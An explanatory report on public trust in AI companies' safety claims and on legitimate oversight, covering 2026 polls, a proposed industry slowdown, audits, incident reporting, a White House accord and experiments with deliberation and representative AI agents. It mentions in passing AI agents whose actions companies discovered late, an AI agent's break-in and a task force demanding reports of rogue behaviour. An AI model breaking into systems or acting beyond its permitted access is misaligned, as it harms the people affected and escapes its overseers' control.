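The ratio can be close to 1 even if the company is honest, because a company with poor tests would also call unsafe systems safe. OpenAI, for example, did not know for months what some of its own agents had done. People who suspect a company of hiding problems and people who suspect it of missing them can therefore discount the same statement equally.

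*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a 2026 paper that argues for independent certification, states that companies that invest heavily in safety cannot reliably distinguish their products from those that "merely claim responsibility". If careful and careless companies publish the same assurances, the assurances don't help the public tell them apart. Careful companies then get little public credit for the money they spend.

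The paper also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts doubted that companies would handle AI responsibly. The experts presumably understood the technology far better, so ignorance of how AI works probably doesn't explain most of the public's distrust.

In practice, people do not multiply odds. They may never hear about an audit, or may reject it because the other party praised it. Still, the formula shows what kind of evidence should change their minds.

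### When companies warn instead of reassure

A company that calls its own technology dangerous seems to be speaking against its interests, so its warning should be more persuasive than its reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks a company would be 40% likely to issue a warning if AI were dangerous and 5% likely if it were not, because a false alarm would scare off customers. A warning would then raise the listener's belief that AI is dangerous from 50% to 89%. If the listener thinks alarm is good advertising, the 5% might become 35%, and the warning would raise the belief only to 53%.

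In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in an essay that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace, as Foster (2026) reported in *AI leaders call for a slowdown*. He asked the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

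*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators. Amodei also wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but notes that other forces were still pushing them to go faster. President Trump, for example, opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage.

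The waiver made it easier to see the warnings as self-interested. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. A joint slowdown would also protect the leading companies, since rivals would have more trouble catching up if the leaders persuaded the government to impose the same pace on everyone.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But they also proposed a way to structure safety talks, so they did not conclude from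 the companies' motives that the danger was invented.

The lawsuit shows that some customers hold the self-interest theory, but not how many. The best evidence on the wider public is a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 September (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). About half of respondents said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products look more powerful or important, which is the exaggeration theory. Neither answer covers the suspicion that the companies wanted to limit competition, and the poll ended before the subscribers sued.

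Half the public thinks the leaders are sincere, and 74% have little or no trust in them. If the two polls are comparable, at least 24% of adults hold both views (50 + 74 − 100). The two views can be consistent. The researcher who left Anthropic claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Someone who agrees with him has equally good reasons to believe the warnings and to distrust the people who keep building AI.

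People can also believe in the danger without trusting the leaders. In the Politico poll, 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so at least 13% of the sample saw this risk without saying that the leaders sincerely believed in it. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of those who voted for Trump.

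### Whether the warnings changed opinion

The public largely agreed with the call for a slowdown, but there is little sign that the call caused this. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in late September. In YouGov's May poll, the figure was already 68% or higher among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

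Public opinion of AI even improved soon afterwards. In September, Navigator Research found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. In early October, the figures were 46% and 45%. The change may be due to Trump's campaign against the warnings, good news about AI, or chance. These polls did not interview the same people before and after the essay, so they cannot isolate its effect.

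Question wording also affects how strong support for a slowdown appears. When Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down while 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

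The 30% presumably think that nobody can evaluate these systems well enough at present, so a company's own safety test results are unlikely to satisfy them.

Support for slowing AI has limits. In August, Just Capital (2026) found that 40% of Americans would regard a loss of US technological or military dominance as a major problem if AI development paused, and 35% said the same about the difficulty of getting companies in other countries to cooperate (the groups overlap). People with these concerns could believe a warning about AI and still oppose acting on it.

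A warning should carry more weight when the speaker gives something up by acting on it. If Anthropic slows down alone, it falls behind its rivals, and a company that did not believe in the danger would have little reason to do this. Promising to slow down if everyone else does is a much smaller sacrifice. Some evidence suggests that the public notices such sacrifices. In the spring, Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) invited Americans to discuss AI in their own words, and people from both parties praised Anthropic for refusing government demands. But a refusal can also be good publicity, and praise for a company's courage doesn't show that people believe its safety claims.

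### Audits

People may doubt a company's claims about the safety of its own AI, and in principle an outside auditor solves that problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, reports that research in several industries consistently shows audits make an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting alone. It also cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to companies' assessments of themselves, and even to direct government testing.

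Quinnipiac's results are consistent with this. Of the adults it surveyed, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Some of the supporters trust the companies' leaders. Since at most 14% of the sample did not support the standards, at least 10% must have both trusted the leaders and supported the standards, which is at least two in five of the people who trust the leaders.

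But people who want an audit may still doubt its result. The companies agreed with Trump in late September to voluntary measures that include third-party safety assessments. If a company can choose and pay its assessor, then hire a different one the next year, a suspicious listener may see a real chance that the assessor will favour the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a favourable audit could also help a company defend itself in court, which the listener may see as another motive for seeking one.

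A second auditor adds much only if it does its own work. If two independent auditors would each approve 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, approval from both raises a 50% belief that a system is safe to 91%. If both rely on documents that the company selected, an omission misleads both, and the second approval adds little.

The results from other industries may not carry over to advanced AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* compares trust in AI with trust in a car, which depends on how the manufacturer built it and how it performs on the road. Cars crash often enough for people to learn which approvals deserve their trust. But the worst outcomes people fear from AI have not happened, so nobody can compare auditors by how well they predicted them.

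### Labels, explanations and incident reports

The experiments on manipulation, perceived bias and explanatory videos give some idea of how people react to labels and explanations, but they were all about ordinary chatbots, not the safety of advanced systems.

Warnings can make people warier of AI systems. In a study by Smith and colleagues, warning labels lowered trust in a manipulative chatbot, and in another study, accusations of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. Neither study tested a reassuring label, such as a mark showing that a model had passed a safety test. People who heed warnings may still ignore a reassuring label, especially if they think the company designed it.

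Explanations had a weaker effect. The video about next-word prediction hardly changed trust but made viewers surer of their ratings, so a company that explains how its model works might only make people more confident in their existing opinion of it.

Incident reports can both weaken and strengthen trust in a company's safety claims. People learn that something went wrong, but they also see that the company admits its problems. If they expect the company to report serious incidents, its silence is evidence that none occurred. For example, a listener who thought there was a 50% chance of a serious incident in the last three months has reason to lower that estimate if the company reports nothing.

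| What the listener thinks of the company | Share of incidents it reports | Belief in an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| It reports nearly everything | 90% | 9% |
| It notices half of its incidents and reports 90% of those | 45% | 35% |
| It reports very little | 10% | 47% |

On these illustrative numbers, a quarter with no reported incidents is much more reassuring from a company with a record of disclosure than from a secretive company. The middle row describes a company that is honest but does not watch its systems closely. OpenAI has disclosed many incidents but discovered a number of them late, so a lack of reports from it is weaker evidence of safety than its willingness to report might suggest.

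This calculation concerns what listeners should conclude. No participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment or the video experiment saw an incident report, so we cannot determine from these experiments whether people reason this way or simply remember the break-in.

### Higher trust or better-placed trust

An audit or label can raise trust without helping people tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable a system or speaker is. For example, people might hear 100 safety claims, 70 of them true, and at first believe half of the true ones and half of the false ones. A publicity campaign might raise both shares to 70%, while good audits would raise belief in the true claims to 90% and lower belief in the false ones to 30%.

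| Situation | True claims believed | False claims believed | Share of all claims believed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 50 |
| After the campaign | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 42 |
| After the audits | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 16 |

In this made-up example, a survey that measured only trust in AI would find the campaign and the audits about equally successful. But the campaign leaves people with more than twice as many mistakes as the audits do, and it increases the number of false claims they believe. If believing a false safety claim does five times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the campaign raises total harm from 110 to 126 units, while the audits cut it to 52. Companies and regulators therefore should not measure success by a rise in trust.

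The polls in this section measure only how much people trust AI systems. The quiz with the fictitious chatbot Theta came closer to measuring calibration, because the researchers knew which replies were right. Participants relied on the wrong replies at least as much as on the right ones.

The same test is much harder to run on claims about advanced AI. Researchers can mark a quiz answer within seconds, but they may have to wait years to learn whether a company was right to call a model safe, and a long period without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures a day for a model that people use a million times a day. This limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

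Researchers could study how people judge safety claims by using systems whose reliability they control. They could tell participants that a system had passed or failed a test, vary whether the tester was the developer, an auditor paid by the developer or an unconnected auditor, and make some of the verdicts wrong. Participants would then decide how far to rely on the system and see what happened. This could show whether people give an independent verdict the extra weight it deserves, and whether they stop trusting an auditor that approved an unreliable system. It would reveal little about how people judge claims about catastrophic risks, where they cannot learn from repeated failures.

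## What oversight people would accept as legitimate

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but majorities also doubt the government that would write the rules and the companies that would have to follow them. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and Gottfried and colleagues published the results in June. Of those adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. At least 26% (67 + 59 − 100) had little or no confidence in either.

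Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October and only 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more. Quinnipiac found that 86% support independent safety standards, while Pew found that 67% doubt the government can regulate AI effectively. If the two polls are comparable, at least 53% of adults hold both views (86 + 67 − 100).

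### How people can want rules and distrust the regulators

A rule can be worth having even if it will probably fail. Regulation is worth supporting if its benefit, multiplied by the chance that it works, is greater than the cost of trying. Someone who thinks the benefit is ten times the cost should support it if they think it has more than a 10% chance of working. If they gave the government a 30% chance of success, they would probably tell a pollster they had little confidence in it, but they would still be right to want the rules.

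This assumes that a failed regulator only wastes money. Some people fear worse, for example that a regulator would shield big companies from competitors or control what chatbots may say. If failure does harm H, the condition becomes pB − (1 − p)H > C. With B = 10, H = 5 and C = 1, p must be above 40%. Doubts about a regulator's competence should therefore weaken support for regulation much less than doubts about its motives.

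Pew's questions fit this distinction, since they covered whether the government would regulate "effectively" and whether companies would act "responsibly". Many respondents may expect the government to be clumsy and companies to be selfish, which would make it reasonable to want the government to restrain the companies.

"The government" can also mean whoever is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 points among Republicans. A Democrat can distrust the regulators Trump appoints and still want an agency that will remain after he leaves office.

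### Three sources of legitimacy

Here, an authority is legitimate if people accept its right to decide even when they dislike a decision. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from having a say, for example by voting, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Few passengers have voted on aircraft safety rules, but they accept the rules because planes rarely crash.

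Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process connecting people's say to the results is open, whether officials answer for what they do, and whether they listen. She argues that giving people a say and producing good results can partly make up for each other. A good process cannot make up for the lack of either, but a corrupt or biased one discredits both. On this view, people will hardly notice a well-run audit of an AI company, but one captured auditor could discredit the whole arrangement.

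The table applies the three sources to four ways of overseeing AI. The last column comes from Navigator Research, which asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

| Arrangement | Public's say | Process | Results | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-regulation | Only as customers | Mostly private | Staff know the systems best, but the company gains from a release | 21% |
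| Government agency | Indirect, through elections | Public rules and appeals to courts | Can stop a release, if it has enough experts | 33% (a new federal agency) |
| Independent auditors | None | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Can find faults but not stop a release | 48% (independent experts) |
| International body | Very indirect, through national governments | Negotiation between states | Could cover companies in rival countries | 21% |

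Independent experts came first, even though the public would have no say over them. Many people therefore seem to care more about whether the overseer has a stake in the outcome than about taking part themselves. But 52% did not include the experts among their three choices, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The experts and the new agency also have an advantage over the existing government because they have no record yet, so respondents could imagine them at their best.

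Auditors cannot provide all the oversight themselves. An auditor might report that a model helps an amateur hacker break into a protected system in 3% of attempts. Expertise in testing doesn't settle whether 3% is acceptable, because that is a judgement about who should bear which risks. Somebody with a better claim to speak for the public has to set the limit, which is a reason to combine auditors with an agency or a legislature.

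An agency has the best claim to that role, but the Pew figures suggest that public acceptance of it would shift with each new president. An international body would avoid that problem, but voters would have less influence over its decisions. Few Americans chose that option in the poll, perhaps because it gave the United Nations as an example.

### What people in seven countries preferred

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested which features of regulation attract support. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries, through online panels. Each person saw nine pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. In each pair they chose the one they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. The proposals varied at random in three features:

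- the purpose, either protecting people's safety from AI or strengthening innovation
- the author, either government authorities or technology firms
- the level, either national or international

In this conjoint experiment, a computer assigned each proposal's features, so differences in how often people chose proposals with a given feature show that feature's effect.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Purpose | Author | Level |
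|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
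| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Who wrote the rules and whether they were national or international each made a difference of only about 3 points. These effects roughly add up, so we can estimate that safety rules that firms write for a single country would win about 53% of the time, and innovation rules that governments write together would win about 47%.

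These preferences were not very strong. People chose the first proposal in the pair 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered about as much as its purpose and much more than its author. Random ordering keeps this from biasing the results, but the order effect suggests that many people chose quickly. About 39% also failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Those who passed had slightly clearer preferences.

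People wanted governments to write the rules for AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference between government and firms for AI at work. They also favored international rules more for war than for work or policing, which makes sense because a country gains little from restricting its own weapons if its rivals do not.

The study also suggests that support for regulation doesn't depend on trusting the regulator. People who thought AI was risky or who knew more about it supported regulation more strongly, but trust in the government, trust in technology firms and left–right ideology made no detectable difference.

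Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation, the market and national freedom of action, fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans. They expect such mismatches to provoke resistance and weaken confidence in institutions. This prediction may be too strong, because on average people rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale. People seem willing to support many kinds of rules, including ones that firms write.

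The experiment offered only governments and firms as authors, so it provides no evidence about independent auditors, whom Americans picked most often in Navigator's poll. Participants were also asked to choose between "safety" and "innovation" without being told how much of one they would lose by choosing the other.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted the major AI companies at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord. Its commitments are voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. They have four layers: controls on the models, internal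 monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

By the end of December, each company should have an in-house safety team and an outside auditor, and should have announced when its technical safeguards will arrive. By the end of January, it should also have its own minimum standards for those safeguards. The end of January is also the target, but not a firm deadline, for a compliance review by independent board members.

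The public has little say in the accord. An elected president arranged it, but it isn't a law, so Congress did not vote on it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The process is even weaker. Each company hires its own auditor, the auditors have no deadline, and none of the five promises is to publish their findings. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before their internal standards are due. If the auditor's job is to check a company against its own standards, a company with low standards will pass easily.

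Having four layers helps less than it seems to, because the company employs, appoints or pays the people in every layer, and they all depend largely on what its staff tell them. A problem that the staff miss or hide could get past all four. If each layer instead caught 60% of dangerous problems independently, only about 3% (0.4⁴) would get past all four.

The accord also differs from the policy that 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they supported, which would require companies to meet independent standards. Under the accord, companies write the minimum standards themselves, and no law makes them comply.

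The best case for the accord is its speed and the results it could produce. Companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while Congress would probably need much longer to set up an agency. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If an auditor publicly failed a model and the company then held it back, that would do more for the accord's legitimacy than promises would.

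Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering making the commitments legally binding. That would give voters a say through Congress and the auditors something to enforce. At the signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. If Schmidt is right, a voluntary scheme with a secretive process could weaken that confidence after the first serious failure.

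### How much weight mistaken beliefs should get

Some people would say that policymakers should correct the public's misconceptions before consulting it. Many Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers. Someone who believes this might want a law that makes companies delete the faulty record behind each false reply, although usually there is no such record. Lundgren and Tallberg found that preferences about regulation also depend on how risky people think AI is. People can be wrong about those risks.

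The other side holds that public distrust often reflects a real conflict of interest. Someone who misunderstands how a model produces text can still be right that its maker profits from releasing it early. OpenAI, for example, knew about the Medicare breach for weeks before it told the Australian government, which is a good reason to distrust the company. Waiting for a better-informed public would also leave the decisions to companies and officials, and the companies would supply much of the public's information.

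AI experts in Pew's 2025 survey doubted the companies almost as much as the public did, so knowledge does not seem to remove distrust. In the seven-country study, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulation. The questions covered topics such as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), so the results don't show what would happen if people learned how language models work. Still, there is no sign that a better-informed public would want companies left alone.

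But distrust does not closely match conflicts of interest either. A partisan gap in confidence in the companies opened between 2024 and 2026, while their commercial interests stayed much the same, so some of the distrust must depend on people's politics.

Policymakers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating beliefs about how a model works from beliefs about who gains from it. Engineers should have more say than the public on the technical content of a rule, which depends on how models work. But people don't need to understand a language model to have a sound opinion about who gains, which matters for deciding who may make the rule. For example, a law requiring companies to report a break-in by an AI agent within a few days would work equally well whether or not voters thought a programmer had told the agent to do it.

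What remains in dispute is whether people would want different rules if they knew more. If not, correcting them first only causes delay.

### What deliberation changes

A deliberative poll tests this directly. Researchers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced reading material that experts have vetted. Participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the same poll again. James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. A citizens' assembly follows similar steps but usually ends with joint recommendations.

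*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used data from four American deliberative polls. In one, Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, 393 Americans considered questions such as how human-like a chatbot should be and whether it should adapt to each user. The other three were about voting reform, climate and energy, and taxes and benefits.

The researchers then had 4,088 people discuss one of the same topics with one of six chatbots for about ten minutes. A control group chatted about travel. On the questions from Meta's forum, 44% of those who discussed the topic said the chat had changed their views.

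| Result | Deliberative polls | Chats with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which average opinion moved | (the standard for comparison) | Tended to match the polls |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans (0–10 scale) | Shrank by 0.31 | No detectable change |
| Spread of opinion | Narrowed | Widened slightly |

The control group's opinions did not change in line with the polls, so the match came from discussing the topic. The wider spread of opinions after the chats could be chance, since the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

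The results partly support those who want to inform the public first. People's opinions about AI shift when they learn more, and tend to shift in the same direction whether they learn from a chatbot or from experts and each other. But only the discussions between people brought the parties closer. Reading a correction may change someone's opinion without showing them why others disagree, and a divided public needs both the correction and that understanding. Even when opinions shift in the same direction, people may not have changed their minds for the same reasons.

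Meta's forum cannot show whether deliberation reduces distrust. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not who should oversee the companies that make them. Meta also sells chatbots, so someone who suspects AI companies of steering the public might suspect the forum too. In a better test, an organiser not paid by any of the companies would ask people, before and after deliberating, which of the four arrangements they would accept.

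### AI agents that represent people

Deliberation is expensive, and few people can take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested a substitute in which an AI agent interviews a person about their views and then argues for those views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system writes the resulting policy.

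They first ran about 6,000 discussions in which AI also played the people being represented. Each group had to divide a budget among four priorities, for example consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers measured a person's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one that person wanted:

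similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences for the four priorities)

If someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group settles on 25% each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its demands in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. These are flaws in the process, because the budget should not depend on which company's model represents you. In an earlier trial with open-ended questions, the agents reached agreement at the first opportunity every time, so they did a poor job of representing a public that disagrees.

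Next, 746 Americans each went through three processes in random order: taking part in person in a discussion with AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part in person, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single system. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and taking part in person. That figure matches one of their questionnaires, but on the 10-point scale agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

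For fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference from taking part in person could be due to chance. So people found having an agent speak for them about as fair as speaking for themselves, but less satisfying. This is useful for Scharpf's and Schmidt's distinction because it suggests that a process can seem fair without giving people as much of a say as they want. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion".

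The experiment is also relevant to mistaken beliefs because it suggests that opinions about AI policy can change. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part in person and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them, though some of this change is probably noise from people who could not reproduce their first answer. People who delegate the discussion to agents miss some of the opportunity to change their minds.

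Agents would be most useful for subjects that need technical training or for information that companies and governments can't share. The public is also least able to check whether its agents did a good job in those cases. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

The budget was also a low-stakes test of legitimacy, since the result affected nobody. People who already used AI and felt positive about it were more satisfied with all three processes. A government that relied on such agents would therefore have the most trouble convincing people who distrust AI, whose acceptance it would need most.
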